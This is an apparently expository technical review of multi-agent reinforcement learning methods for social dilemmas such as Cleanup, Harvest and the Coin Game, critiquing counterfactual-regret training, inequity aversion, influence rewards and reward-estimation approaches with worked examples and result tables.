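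In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, driving this regret to zero leads the players' average strategies to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Zinkevich and colleagues used this method to solve simplified versions of Texas Hold'em with up to about 10¹² game states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. The players in such a game have no mutual benefit to lose, so selfish regret does no damage. In other games, the method is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, although Gibson used it to build the program that won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

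Multi-agent learning continues to use regret in both ways. *TRACER* (2026) applies the poker definition to teams of language models that reason together. *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019) has an agent consider several actions and compute its regret for each from its own Q-values. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) is closer to Shi and colleagues' work because its "altruistic regret" measures a partner's shortfall. However, it sums the shortfall over a whole interaction and measures it against what the partner would get if both players followed a cooperative solution, rather than what one different action would have brought.

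### How training works

In Shi and colleagues' method, each agent has two neural networks. One is its policy, which sees only the agent's own observations. The other is a *reward model*, which takes every agent's observations and actions and predicts every agent's reward. Training repeats five steps:

1. All agents act, and the program stores their observations, actions and rewards.
2. Every 1,000 steps, each reward model updates on a batch of 256 stored steps to reduce its squared error, $\lVert \Phi_i(o,a) - r \rVert^2$, where Φ_i(o, a) is the list of predicted rewards and r the list of actual ones.
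3. For each step of play, the program feeds the model the agent's real action and then each alternative, leaving the co-players' actions unchanged, and adds up the co-players' predicted rewards each time.
4. It subtracts the total for the real action from the highest total. This is the regret.
5. The policy updates with PPO on the agent's extrinsic reward minus α times the regret.

Each agent has only five to eight actions, so trying them all adds little to training time, less than 5% by the researchers' estimate. After training, the agents discard the reward models and act on their own observations.

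The method therefore needs training in which each agent's model can learn from all agents' observations and rewards. It does not need a simulator that can rerun a step, because the model learns about an alternative action from other times the agent took it in a similar situation. The model has little data on actions the agent rarely takes.

Shi and colleagues support this step with a proof that a learned model can isolate the parts of the game's state that determine each agent's reward. One of its assumptions is that the agents' observations and rewards together reveal the full state. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent sees only part of the map, so some areas may be out of everyone's sight. The networks have a memory of earlier observations, which helps, but the proof doesn't cover games where part of the state is hidden. Shi and colleagues also don't report how accurate the model's predictions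 were for actions that agents didn't take. Moghaddasi's wildfire experiments showed that a network can predict totals well and still misjudge what each action contributes, although predicting one step's reward should be much easier than predicting a whole episode's return.

### Two decisions in Harvest

Suppose five agents are playing Harvest with α = 2, the weight Shi and colleagues used for this game. Agent A stands beside an apple, and B is about to step onto it. C is eating another apple elsewhere, and D and E are walking. If A and B both go for the apple, A gets it. B is also within range of A's fining beam, and hitting B with it lowers A's reward by 1 and B's by 50.

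| A's action | A's reward | Co-players' total | Regret | A's training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine B | −1 | −48 | 50 | −1 − 2 × 50 = −101 |

The other five actions (turning and moving in other directions) have the same results as staying put. The co-players' best total is 2, when B and C eat one apple each. A selfish agent would take the apple, but an agent trained on regret leaves it to B and learns very quickly not to fire.

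The group gets two apples whether A or B eats the contested one, so A's restraint doesn't help the group. With α = 1, A would be indifferent. With α = 2, A prefers to let B have the apple, and two agents with this preference could each leave it to the other.

Now suppose A is alone in a corner of the map beside the last apple of a patch. C is still eating elsewhere.

| A's action | A's reward | Co-players' total | Regret | A's training reward |
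|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the apple destroys the patch. If the apple has ten empty squares within range, each with a 0.005 chance of growing an apple per step, leaving it would bring the group about five more apples over the next 100 steps, and more once the regrown apples speed up further growth. But the regret is zero when A eats, because no co-player loses anything at that moment. It stays zero afterwards because, although co-players find fewer apples, A no longer has an action that could give them more.

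Likewise, in Cleanup, an agent's co-players receive the same reward at that step whether or not it cleans the river, so both choices have a regret of zero. The signal covers theft, fines and collisions over the same apple, but not the decisions that make Harvest and Cleanup *intertemporal* dilemmas.

### Experiments in eight settings

Shi and colleagues tested the method in four games, each with two group sizes. The Coin Game had three or four players, with one coin colour per player except in the four-player version described below. Cleanup and Harvest had five or seven players. In the fourth game, *level-based foraging*, each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents standing beside the food can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. In their version, agents that collect food together receive double points.

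The paper compares regret with selfish agents, inequity aversion and social value orientation. All of them used PPO and the same network designs, with five runs per setting and 20 million steps of training. The paper shows learning curves but doesn't list final scores, so the table gives the highest mark on each plot's scale as a rough guide to how large the scores were.

| Game | Agents | Weight α | Highest mark for the group's reward |
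|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 3 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 15 and 15 |
| Level-based foraging | 3 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 15 and 15 |
| Harvest | 5 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 1,000 and 800 |
| Cleanup | 5 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 200 and 200 |

According to the paper, agents trained on regret earned the highest group reward in all eight settings. In the Coin Game, they were clearly ahead throughout training. In level-based foraging, they were also more stable from run to run, and the gap was larger with four agents than with three. In Harvest, they kept their advantage when the group grew from five to seven agents.

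The Coin Game result is the easiest to understand because the signal acts directly on the decision whether to steal a coin. With α = 2, stealing gives a training reward of 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, compared with 0 for leaving the coin alone.

In the four-player version, one agent has no coin colour of its own, so every coin it takes belongs to another agent. Shi and colleagues call this agent adversarial and report that their method copes with it. But they describe its best prosocial policy as standing still, and they don't say that they trained it differently from the others. If they also trained it on regret, with α = 5, the training strongly discouraged it from taking coins. The experiment would then show that the method can restrain an agent that can only collect coins at others' expense. It would not show that the other agents can defend themselves against a selfish one.

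Agents trained on this signal probably can't protect themselves from defectors. An agent that minimises its co-players' shortfall keeps cooperating with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, the penalty for defecting is larger against a defector (4) than against a cooperator (3), so the signal discourages retaliation more than unprovoked harm. Shi and colleagues list robustness against exploitation by defectors as future work.

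Level-based foraging is less of a social dilemma, since an agent that helps to collect food also earns points itself, but the agents still have to coordinate. If a partner is already trying to collect food that takes two agents, standing aside leaves the partner with nothing, so training on regret encourages the agent to join in. If the partner isn't trying, the agent can't collect the food alone, and its regret is zero whatever it does. Two agents that both ignore the food therefore have no regret. This is a counterexample to the suggestion in the paper's appendix that, with α = 1, any stable outcome gives the group its highest total reward.

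### Weak competitors and strong weights

The three competing methods were probably weaker than they could have been. Shi and colleagues chose α for their own method after preliminary experiments, but used one fixed setting for each competitor in all eight cases. They describe these settings as the original papers' defaults, but for inequity aversion they set the penalties for being behind and being ahead both to 0.5. The penalty for being ahead was ten times larger than the one that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues, and a strong penalty of this kind had stopped Mohamed and colleagues' agents from harvesting in Clean Up.

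The version of social value orientation differs more. McKee and colleagues' formula is undefined when the agent's own reward is zero, which is common in these games, so Shi and colleagues replaced it with

$$r_i + 0.5\,\operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i} r_j,\; r_i\Big)$$

where atan2 gives the angle in radians. (They also add a tiny constant to r_i.) This version has no target angle. It pays the agent more as the angle grows, and in the Coin Game it fails to make theft unattractive. A thief gains 1 while its co-players lose 2 between them, which gives an angle of −1.11 and a training reward of about 0.45. Leaving the coin gives 0, so stealing still pays. That alone could explain why these agents did worse than those trained on regret.

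The paper does not compare regret with the influence reward, a common reward or, most importantly, a prosocial reward. Without the prosocial comparison, the experiments can't show whether measuring others' rewards against the best alternative helps.

The weights also suggest that the agents were more altruistic than the paper implies. Shi and colleagues state that the best α grows in line with N − 1, where N is the number of agents, and that this makes an agent value each co-player's welfare as much as its own. But the formula adds up the co-players' rewards instead of averaging them, so an agent gives each co-player equal weight when α = 1. At the weights in the table, each co-player's reward counts two to five times as much as the agent's own. Willis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could cooperate while still favouring themselves.

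The weights don't follow the stated rule either. The rule gives 2 for three agents, which matches the experiments, but it gives 3 for four agents (the experiments used 5), 4 for five (they used 2) and 6 for seven (they used 3). The paper cites ablation studies in support of the rule, but its appendix contains none. So no results have been published for other values of α, or for versions of the method with a part removed.

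### The unexplained gains in Cleanup and Harvest

Higher group rewards in Cleanup and Harvest are surprising if regret is zero for cleaning the river and for sparing the last apple. Shi and colleagues give a possible explanation in their appendix, where they treat the co-players' highest possible total as a baseline that cancels out of the average policy update. The signal would then be equivalent to prosocial reward, which gives credit for cleaning.

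The proof covers only the current step's baseline. Because the baseline is part of the reward here, later baselines also affect what the agent learns. If an agent's cleaning lets its co-players eat ten more apples later, a prosocial agent gets credit for all ten. An agent trained on regret gets none, because the best total the co-players could have had over those steps rises by ten along with their actual total. The equivalence therefore holds for decisions whose consequences end immediately, but not for cleaning.

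One possible explanation for the gains is that agents stopped fining each other. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, so four hits in an episode of 1,000 steps take away 204, more than the highest mark on the Cleanup scale. Untrained agents often fire by chance. A selfish agent may be slow to stop because it loses only 1 point for each hit, while an agent with α = 2 loses 101. The plotted totals for Cleanup probably include fines, since the scale extends down to −50 and fines are the only source of negative reward in that game. At least one agent must still have cleaned for any agent to earn apples, but agents sometimes learn to clean for their own benefit. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often agents fined, cleaned or left apples to regrow.

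Errors in the reward model could also have had an effect. Shi and colleagues prove that if each predicted reward is off by at most ε, the computed regret is off by at most 2(N − 1)ε. With five agents and an ε of 0.1, that is 0.8, almost the reward for one apple. They point out that when the true regret is zero, this limit applies to the entire signal. The true regret is zero for cleaning and for sparing apples, so any regret the agent trains on for these actions is error. Some errors might help by chance, for example if the model wrongly links an agent's cleaning to apples that others are eating at that moment.

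The errors also bias the penalty upwards, because the highest of several predictions is likely to be too high. If the predicted totals for eight equally good actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest will be about 0.14 too high on average. With α = 2, the agent loses 0.28 per step for harm it hasn't done. A constant loss wouldn't change its behaviour, but the model is likely to be less accurate in unfamiliar situations, so the agent could reduce its penalty by staying where the model predicts well. Shi and colleagues recommend a cautious α when predictions are poor, although all the values they used were above 1.

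Shi and colleagues' short training time is another reason for caution. Agents trained on the influence reward usually train five times as long in these games, and Jaques and colleagues' best Cleanup groups earned nearly twice the highest mark on Shi and colleagues' scale. The two studies used different training settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the new curves may mainly show which agents learn faster at the start.

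### What the theory guarantees when effects are immediate

Shi and colleagues state that adding regret to the reward leaves the game's equilibria unchanged if an agent's action has no immediate effect on its co-players' rewards, given the state of the game and what everyone else does. Every action the agent could take then gives its co-players the same total reward, so the highest possible total equals the actual one and regret is always zero. The agent therefore trains on its extrinsic reward alone, and the equilibria cannot change.

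This guarantee is little help in a social dilemma. The problem there is the equilibria that selfish agents reach, so a method that leaves those equilibria unchanged doesn't resolve the dilemma.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails in their experiments, because theft in the Coin Game and fines in Cleanup and Harvest hurt the target immediately. They conclude that the method should be most useful in such games, because regret gives the agent something to learn from only when the condition fails. They report no game in which immediate effects made training fail, and the Coin Game is among their clearest successes. The theoretical guarantee does not hold in these games, because regret above zero changes the agents' incentives and the proof no longer determines which outcomes are stable.

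## Why immediate effects are a hard case

The theoretical guarantee for counterfactual regret covers only delayed effects, which is odd because immediate harms should be the easiest for a learning agent to trace to their cause. Stealing a coin reduces its owner's reward by 2 at the same step, whereas stripping a Harvest patch leaves others with fewer apples only much later.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their proof, which assumes that agents have no immediate effects on co-players. This assumption explains why the proof fails in the Coin Game, but not why training would fail there, and their agents did well in that game. When all effects are delayed, the agent learns nothing from regret. It can then learn restraint only from its own extrinsic reward, which works only if the harm it causes eventually affects it too.

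### Who pays, and when

Suppose taking a resource pays an agent 1 now and costs both the agent and its co-player 2 ten steps later. Taking it is worth this much to the agent:

$$1 - 2\gamma^{10}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth 0.35 times as much as an immediate one, so the agent still gains 0.30. With a γ of 0.99, it is worth 0.90 times as much, and the agent loses 0.81. The agent breaks even at a γ of about 0.93.

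Two short-sighted agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does 0.30 better by taking the resource, whatever the other does, but if both take it, each ends up with −0.39 instead of 0. Two far-sighted agents face no dilemma. Each does best by leaving the resource alone even if the other takes it, so foresight is enough and neither has to care about the other.

Now suppose only the co-player loses the 2, and loses it immediately, as in the Coin Game. The agent gains 1 from taking, whatever the value of γ. If it gives its co-player's reward a weight of w, taking is worth 1 − 2w, so it refrains only if w is above 0.5.

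The two cases differ both in when the harm arrives and in who bears it, so comparing them does not by itself show that immediate harm is the harder kind. The table separates these differences by giving the weight that an agent must exceed before it holds back.

| Who loses 2, and when | Weight needed at γ = 0.9 | Weight needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents, at once | None | None |
| Both agents, ten steps later | 0.43 | None |
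| Only the co-player, at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the co-player, ten steps later | 1.43 | 0.55 |

Delaying the harm to a given victim never makes restraint easier. An agent that gives its co-player's reward a weight of 0.52 would leave the co-player's coin alone if the co-player lost 2 immediately. It would take the coin if that loss came ten steps later, because the discounted harm counts for less and the agent's gain is still 1.

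The Coin Game is hard for selfish agents because an agent that takes another's coin bears none of the resulting harm, whereas in Cleanup and Harvest agents bear a share of the delayed harm they cause. None of the standard test games has a delayed harm that falls entirely on others, so comparing results between these games cannot separate the effect of when the harm occurs from the effect of who bears it.

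The threshold of 0.5 can also be expressed as a share of reward. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider agents that each keep a proportion of their own reward and pass the rest to the others. They define a game's *general self-interest level* as the largest proportion agents can keep while the best outcome for the group is still in every agent's interest, whatever the others do. If two agents each keep a share s and pass the rest to the other, an agent gets s − 2(1 − s) for stealing a coin. This is negative when s is below two-thirds, so the level is two-thirds. For the far-sighted agents in the delayed example, the level is 1, because they can keep all their reward and still hold back.

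### How far ahead an agent has to look

The argument so far is arithmetic, but the role of foresight now has some experimental support. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) analyzes when self-interested learners can sustain cooperation. It proves that a set of policies is stable under two common kinds of reinforcement learning if, in every situation, the action each policy prescribes gives its agent a strictly higher expected return than any other action.

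The basic example is the donation game, in which an agent can give up an amount of reward c to give its co-player a larger amount b. The co-player benefits immediately, and the agent gets nothing in return. If the game has only one round, mutual defection is the only stable outcome, however much the agents value the future.

Geng and colleagues then let the agents' behaviour change the environment. Cooperation brings the co-player a benefit of b_A in a productive state and only b_B in a degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state at the next step, and mutual cooperation restores the productive one. Cooperating in both states is stable if

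$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b_A - b_B}$$

With the values in the simulation (b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1), an agent that defects once gains 1 immediately and loses 3 at the next step, so cooperation is stable for any γ above one-third. This threshold depends on the agent's own later loss, not on the co-player's immediate loss of 5.

In 100 simulated runs with γ at 0.999, agents that started out defecting consistently learned to cooperate in both states. So foresight can be enough for cooperation when harm comes back to the agent, at least in a game this small.

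Other kinds of feedback give similar thresholds. The values in the last column are for a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and, as before, a degraded benefit of 2.

| What brings the harm back to the agent | Condition for stable cooperation | Lowest γ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Never stable |
| A degraded environment | γ > c / (b_A − b_B) | 0.33 |
| The same co-player's response in the next round | γ > c / (b − c) | 0.25 |
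| A reputation that others see 90% of the time | 0.9γ > c / b | 0.22 |

The third row is for agents that cooperate if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defect if they made different choices. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is not stable in this sense. The co-player's best response to it is to always cooperate if γ is above c/b, and to always defect otherwise.

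Group size matters because it spreads the feedback more thinly. In a group of k agents, each can pay c into a pool, which the game multiplies by r and divides equally. The multiplier is r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one, and each defector adds 1/k to the chance of degradation. For agents patient enough to restore a degraded state, cooperation is stable only if

$$k < r_A + \gamma(r_A - r_B)$$

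With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and γ close to 1, the limit is 4.4, so cooperation can hold in a group of four but not five. In the simulations, cooperation became less common as groups grew.

Geng and colleagues conclude that feedback timing must match the horizon over which agents evaluate their actions. In their games, the feedback begins at the next step. If the degraded state arrived d steps after a defection, the condition in the example would become γ^d > 1/3. With the common discount factor γ = 0.99, this holds for delays of up to 109 steps. An apple in a thinned Harvest patch takes about 200 steps to regrow, which is too long for γ = 0.99 but not for γ = 0.995.

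This analysis only determines whether cooperation would benefit the agent. It uses exact expected returns, so it assumes the agent has already learned which action led to which loss. Learning this may be the hardest part for a neural network that sees only part of the map.

Agents also won't necessarily reach an outcome just because it is stable. Mutual defection is stable in the repeated and two-state donation games too, and the simulated agents escaped it because they learned from small random samples of play. This sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In a separate test on the Stag Hunt, agents that learned from larger samples took longer to leave mutual defection.

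Agents can even appear to cooperate when defecting would earn each of them more. In the one-round donation game, two identical learners that start with optimistic estimates and explore little can end up cooperating most of the time. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this happens if they choose at random less than 29% of the time. This is probably because identical learners change their behaviour together, so each mostly tries defection while the other is also defecting, which makes defection look worse than it is. The effect disappears with more exploration. Cooperation in a game with immediate harm may therefore result from poor exploration, which a chart of rising group reward would not show.

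### Influence on a co-player that cannot react

The influence reward has a more specific problem with immediate harm. If both players move at the same time, the co-player cannot respond to a choice it hasn't seen. Its action probabilities are then the same whatever the agent does, so

$$p(a_j \mid a_i, z) = p(a_j \mid z) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid z)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid z)\,\big] = 0$$

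In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperator lowers its co-player's payoff from 3 to 0. The agent's influence is zero by definition, and would still be zero if the co-player lost 300.

Jaques and colleagues avoid the problem by letting influencers choose first or by measuring the co-player's action at the next step. Even then, the influence is zero if the game has ended or the co-player would have made the same next move anyway.

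Measuring the next step detects some influence in the Coin Game, but the resulting reward has no reliable connection with theft. A new coin appears after every pickup, and the co-player may turn towards it whether the agent has just taken its own coin or stolen the co-player's. The influence reward may do better in Cleanup and Harvest, where co-players have time to react to where the agent goes.

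Jaques and colleagues ran their main experiments only in Cleanup and Harvest, where influence raised the group's reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the same methods in games of both kinds. It used the Coin Game with two agents and a version of Cleanup with four, in which agents have no cleaning beam and remove waste by walking onto it.

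The results don't show the expected split. Selfish agents and influence agents hardly improved the group's return in either game. Agents trained on the group's total reward did best in both. Kong and colleagues' method, in which agents give part of their reward to co-players that help them, came second, ahead of inequity aversion.

The gifts depend on a counterfactual estimate of a co-player's effect on the giver, rather than the giver's effect on others. Each agent estimates its own expected return given what the co-player did, subtracts the average over what the co-player might have done, and gives more when the difference is larger. The comparison uses the Q-function, so it can include both immediate and delayed effects, which may be why the method worked in both games.

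This is weak evidence against the argument about reactions. The influence reward failed in the Coin Game, as expected, but it also failed in Cleanup, a delayed game where it had worked before. Kong and colleagues' version of Cleanup was harder than the original, and the influence reward may need careful tuning. Still, something other than timing must explain at least one of the two failures.

In another of their games, timing did cause trouble for agents trained on the group's total reward. In a sequential Stag Hunt, an agent can catch a hare alone for a reward of 1 or join others to catch a stag for 10, which the hunters share. An agent leaves the game after its first catch and receives no reward from later catches. Kong and colleagues explain that agents trained on the group's reward therefore tend to wait until the last few steps to avoid missing the reward from others' catches, and probably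 miss the chance to hunt stags together.

### Restraint that others can exploit

An agent that cooperates no matter what its co-player does can lose heavily, as cooperative agents did against selfish ones in the Coin Game. This might suggest cooperation is especially fragile when harm is immediate.

However, exploitation also occurs when effects are delayed. Kong and colleagues placed one agent trained on the group's total reward with three selfish learners in Cleanup. After 30,000 episodes, that agent was doing all the cleaning and earning nothing, while the other three ate the apples. The group's total reward was still much higher than that of four selfish agents, which earned almost nothing.

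When Kong and colleagues put one of their gift-giving agents in the same position, the group's total was about as high. But the gifts led one of the three selfish learners to start cleaning, and the focal agent could collect apples itself.

Being exploited doesn't necessarily make an agent stop cooperating. An agent with a fixed weight above 0.5 on its co-player's reward gets a negative reward from stealing a coin, whatever its co-player does, so further training gives it no incentive to start stealing. Cooperation would break down only if the weight could change.

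Suppose each agent has an owner who cares only about that agent's own score and can choose its weight. Suppose also that each agent can steal once per round. If the other agent steals, stealing in return scores −1 and holding back scores −2. If the other agent holds back, stealing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Stealing scores higher in both cases, so both owners would set the weight below 0.5, and both agents would end up with −1. Neither of these experiments tests this argument about incentives, because the researchers fixed the agents' objectives in advance.

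Reciprocity should be easier when effects are immediate, because the victim finds out about harm at once, as long as it can remember how its co-player has behaved. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, build agents that use only their own past rewards to decide how to behave, with the aim of cooperating with cooperators without letting defectors exploit them. Such an agent can notice a stolen coin at the step when it loses 2 points, but it may not notice an overharvested patch until long after the damage.

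### When help is delayed and nobody sees it

Delay causes a different problem for methods that compare agents' rewards so far, such as inequity aversion, because an agent that has just cleaned the river appears worse off than the others. Mohamed and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of future reward to each agent's running total. They multiply the estimate by (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) to put it on the same scale as the total, where λ sets how quickly past rewards fade. If γ is 0.99 and γλ is 0.95, a position with an expected future return of 10 adds about 2 to the total. The correction helps only if the agent has already learned that cleaning leads to apples.

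Learning such a connection can be difficult even when nobody has a reason to defect. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025; revised 2026) studies agents that benefit from an action they never see. For example, a driver who leaves a parking space free for a neighbour gives a hidden gift, because the neighbour doesn't know that anyone chose not to use the space.

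Their *Manitokan task* takes its name from a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use. Two agents move around a small grid, each with its own locked door, and there is only one key. The task has these steps:

1. One agent finds the key, opens its door and receives 0.5.
2. It drops the key, which brings no immediate reward.
3. The other agent finds the key and opens the second door, also for 0.5.
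4. Both agents receive a further 1 and the episode ends.

Each agent sees only the nine squares around it and has 150 steps. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it. An agent loses no reward by dropping the key after opening the door, and doing so can raise its own total from 0.5 to 1.5, so this is not a social dilemma. The only difficulty is learning that dropping the key leads to the later reward.

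Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, running each one ten times. Every run had 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game. By the end of training, both doors opened less often than if the agents had acted at random.

The best policy would drop the key once per episode, and the algorithms fell short of it in different ways. With VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, which learn values across agents or explore as a team, agents stopped dropping the key altogether and did poorly even at opening their own doors. With others, such as a version of PPO with a shared critic, agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key.

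COMA, which compares an agent's action with the average over its alternatives, also failed. Its agents sometimes dropped the key, but Malenfant and Richards report that the counterfactual baseline pushed the training loss to extreme negative values. A counterfactual comparison helps little if the estimated return doesn't yet reflect the action's consequences.

Counterfactual regret and the influence reward would probably not help either, though the researchers tested neither. Dropping the key doesn't change the other agent's reward at that step, so regret is zero either way. If the other agent is too far away to see the key, dropping it doesn't change that agent's next action, so the influence is also zero.

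Malenfant and Richards then made the task easier by giving agents more information. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help any of the four algorithms they retested. Telling agents what action they had just taken helped one, a plain policy-gradient method with a learned value function, but the other three still failed. Agents trained with the policy-gradient method opened both doors much more often than random agents, though their success varied widely.

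The agents' networks already had memory, but before this change they received no direct record of their own actions. When the shared reward arrived, an agent may have had no way to know that it had dropped the key many steps earlier. The simplest of the four algorithms succeeded once it had this extra input, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem. Missing information doesn't explain why the other algorithms failed with the same input, and Malenfant and Richards leave this partly open. They suggest that PPO may have failed because it limits the size of each policy change.

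To make success more reliable, they added a correction to the policy update. An agent's expected return has an individual part, from opening its own door, and a collective part, from both doors being open. The collective part depends on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing as it learns. The correction is an extra term based on

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_c(a \mid o)]}\;\nabla \hat J_c$$

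where Ĵ_c is an estimate of the collective part and π_c is a policy at the moment when the shared reward arrives. In the full version, π_c belongs to the other agent. In *self-correction*, the agent uses its own policy instead, on the grounds that the two agents are learning the same task.

The derivation assumes that the episode succeeded, and as written the fraction grows without limit as a policy becomes certain. The experiments therefore support the correction better than the mathematics does. After up to 26,000 episodes, agents reached fairly high success rates with or without the correction, but results varied least for those with self-correction. Using the other agent's policy helped less, perhaps because it added noise. Encouraging agents to act more randomly had little effect on the variation.

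Malenfant and Richards also compared self-correction with two versions of LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its actions will change what the other agent learns. Typical success rates were similar by the end of training, but LOLA was less stable, and its median success over all of training was lower than that of the uncorrected agents. Unlike LOLA, self-correction doesn't need access to the other agent's policy, but the designer has to know in advance which part of the reward is collective. Cleanup and Harvest have no collective part, because each apple rewards only the agent that eats it.

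## Estimating others' rewards when they cannot be seen

Prosocial reward, inequity aversion and counterfactual regret all train an agent on the rewards its co-players received. A simulator can supply these rewards, but outside simulation they are usually private. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024) gives the example of an electricity grid where everyone pays less if households avoid peak hours. Only the household itself knows how much comfort it gives up by doing so, and it may not want to share this. Mohamed and colleagues add that rival carmakers have no reason to tell one another their vehicles' objectives.

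Agents could report their rewards, but they could lie. *PIMbot* (2023) describes a similar weakness in robots that send one another rewards as incentives. A manipulative robot can send a large constant that outweighs the recipient's own reward, and the recipient cannot check it. Jin and colleagues' agents instead exchange suggestions about how the others should act, which reveals less but still requires communication.

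Agents can perform worse when they cannot see others' rewards. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five agents in Cleanup for up to a million steps. Agents with a social value orientation, which saw everyone's rewards, clearly outperformed agents that relied on curiosity or the influence reward. In Harvest, the difference was small.

### Using one's own reward as a guide

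Mohamed and colleagues keep the standard social preferences but replace co-players' rewards with estimates. Each agent works out what it would have earned in a co-player's place, which the researchers call *self-reference*. (Another method from October 2026, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), also gives agents only their own rewards, but relies on reciprocity.) Self-reference has four steps:

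1. During training, agent i receives every agent's observations and actions, but only its own rewards.
2. It fits a reward model f_i to its own experience. The model predicts the reward from an observation, the action taken and the next observation.
3. It applies the same model to each co-player's experience, which gives the estimate $\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$.
4. It uses these estimates in a social preference as if they were the co-players' true rewards.

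The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns. An agent that later mostly cleans may stop eating apples, so its recent experience would no longer include rewards from them. To keep the model from forgetting that apples are rewarding, each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training the model on them.

### Changing the reward or the policy update

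The estimates can enter learning in two places. The first is the reward. Agent i keeps a fading total of each agent's rewards, using its own true rewards and its estimates for the others. It can also add the estimate of future reward that corrects for delayed help (the look-ahead):

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + w\gamma\, V_i(o_j'), \qquad w = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

Here e_ij is the fading total, and V_i is agent i's own value function applied to agent j's next observation. The agent then trains on its own reward plus the social preference computed from these totals.

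The second place is the policy update. Besides its own advantage, agent i computes a similar score for each co-player, using its own reward model and value function:

$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o_j') - V_i(o_j)$$

With a prosocial preference, the weight on agent i's action is its own score plus α times its co-players' average score. The agent's reward and value function don't change. (The full method also includes scores from later steps and puts all scores on a common scale.)

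Suppose agent A eats an apple in Cleanup while its only co-player, B, removes waste. A's fading totals are now 4 for itself and 0 for B. A's value function assigns 10 to A's next position. It assigns 18 to B's position before the cleaning and 20 afterwards, because more apples will grow. Let γ be 0.99 and γλ be 0.95, so w is 0.2.

If A's reward includes inequity aversion with a weight of 0.1 on being ahead, A's lead of 4 reduces its reward for the apple from 1 to 0.60. The look-ahead adds 1.98 to A's total and 3.96 to B's, which shrinks A's lead to 2.02 and raises its reward to 0.80. The lead shrinks only because A rates B's position above its own. If A rated the two positions equally, its lead would still be 4.

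With a prosocial preference in the policy update, B's score is 0 + 0.99 × 20 − 18 = 1.8. If A's own score is 0.4 and α is 1, the weight on A's action is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. A's action, eating, therefore gets extra credit for an improvement that B produced, which makes learning noisier, as with ordinary prosocial reward. Self-reference estimates how well a co-player is doing, but it doesn't estimate how the agent's action affected the co-player.

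The policy update can still connect an action to delayed harm. When an agent takes the last apple in a Harvest patch, its value function assigns lower values to nearby co-players' positions at the next step. Their scores become negative, which reduces the credit for taking the apple, whereas counterfactual regret at that step would be zero. The update can make this connection only once the value function has learned that being in a stripped patch is bad.

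### Results against agents that saw true rewards

Mohamed and colleagues tested both versions with five agents in Escape Room, five in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Every agent could see the whole map. They tuned each method on three random seeds and then trained it on eight new ones. The table shows the group's average return, followed in Cleanup and Harvest by the poorest agent's return.

| Training | Escape Room | Cleanup: group | Poorest | Harvest: group | Poorest |
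|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Prosocial, estimates in the update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
| Social value orientation, true rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
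| Social value orientation, estimates in the update | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |

Whether the estimates worked better in the reward or in the policy update depended on the agent's social preference. Inequity aversion did better with them in the reward. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to its co-players' scores, so the agent never loses reward for its lead. The prosocial preference generally did better with them in the update, although its weight on any one co-player shrinks as the group grows. In Escape Room, this combination still worked fairly well with ten agents but failed completely with twelve.

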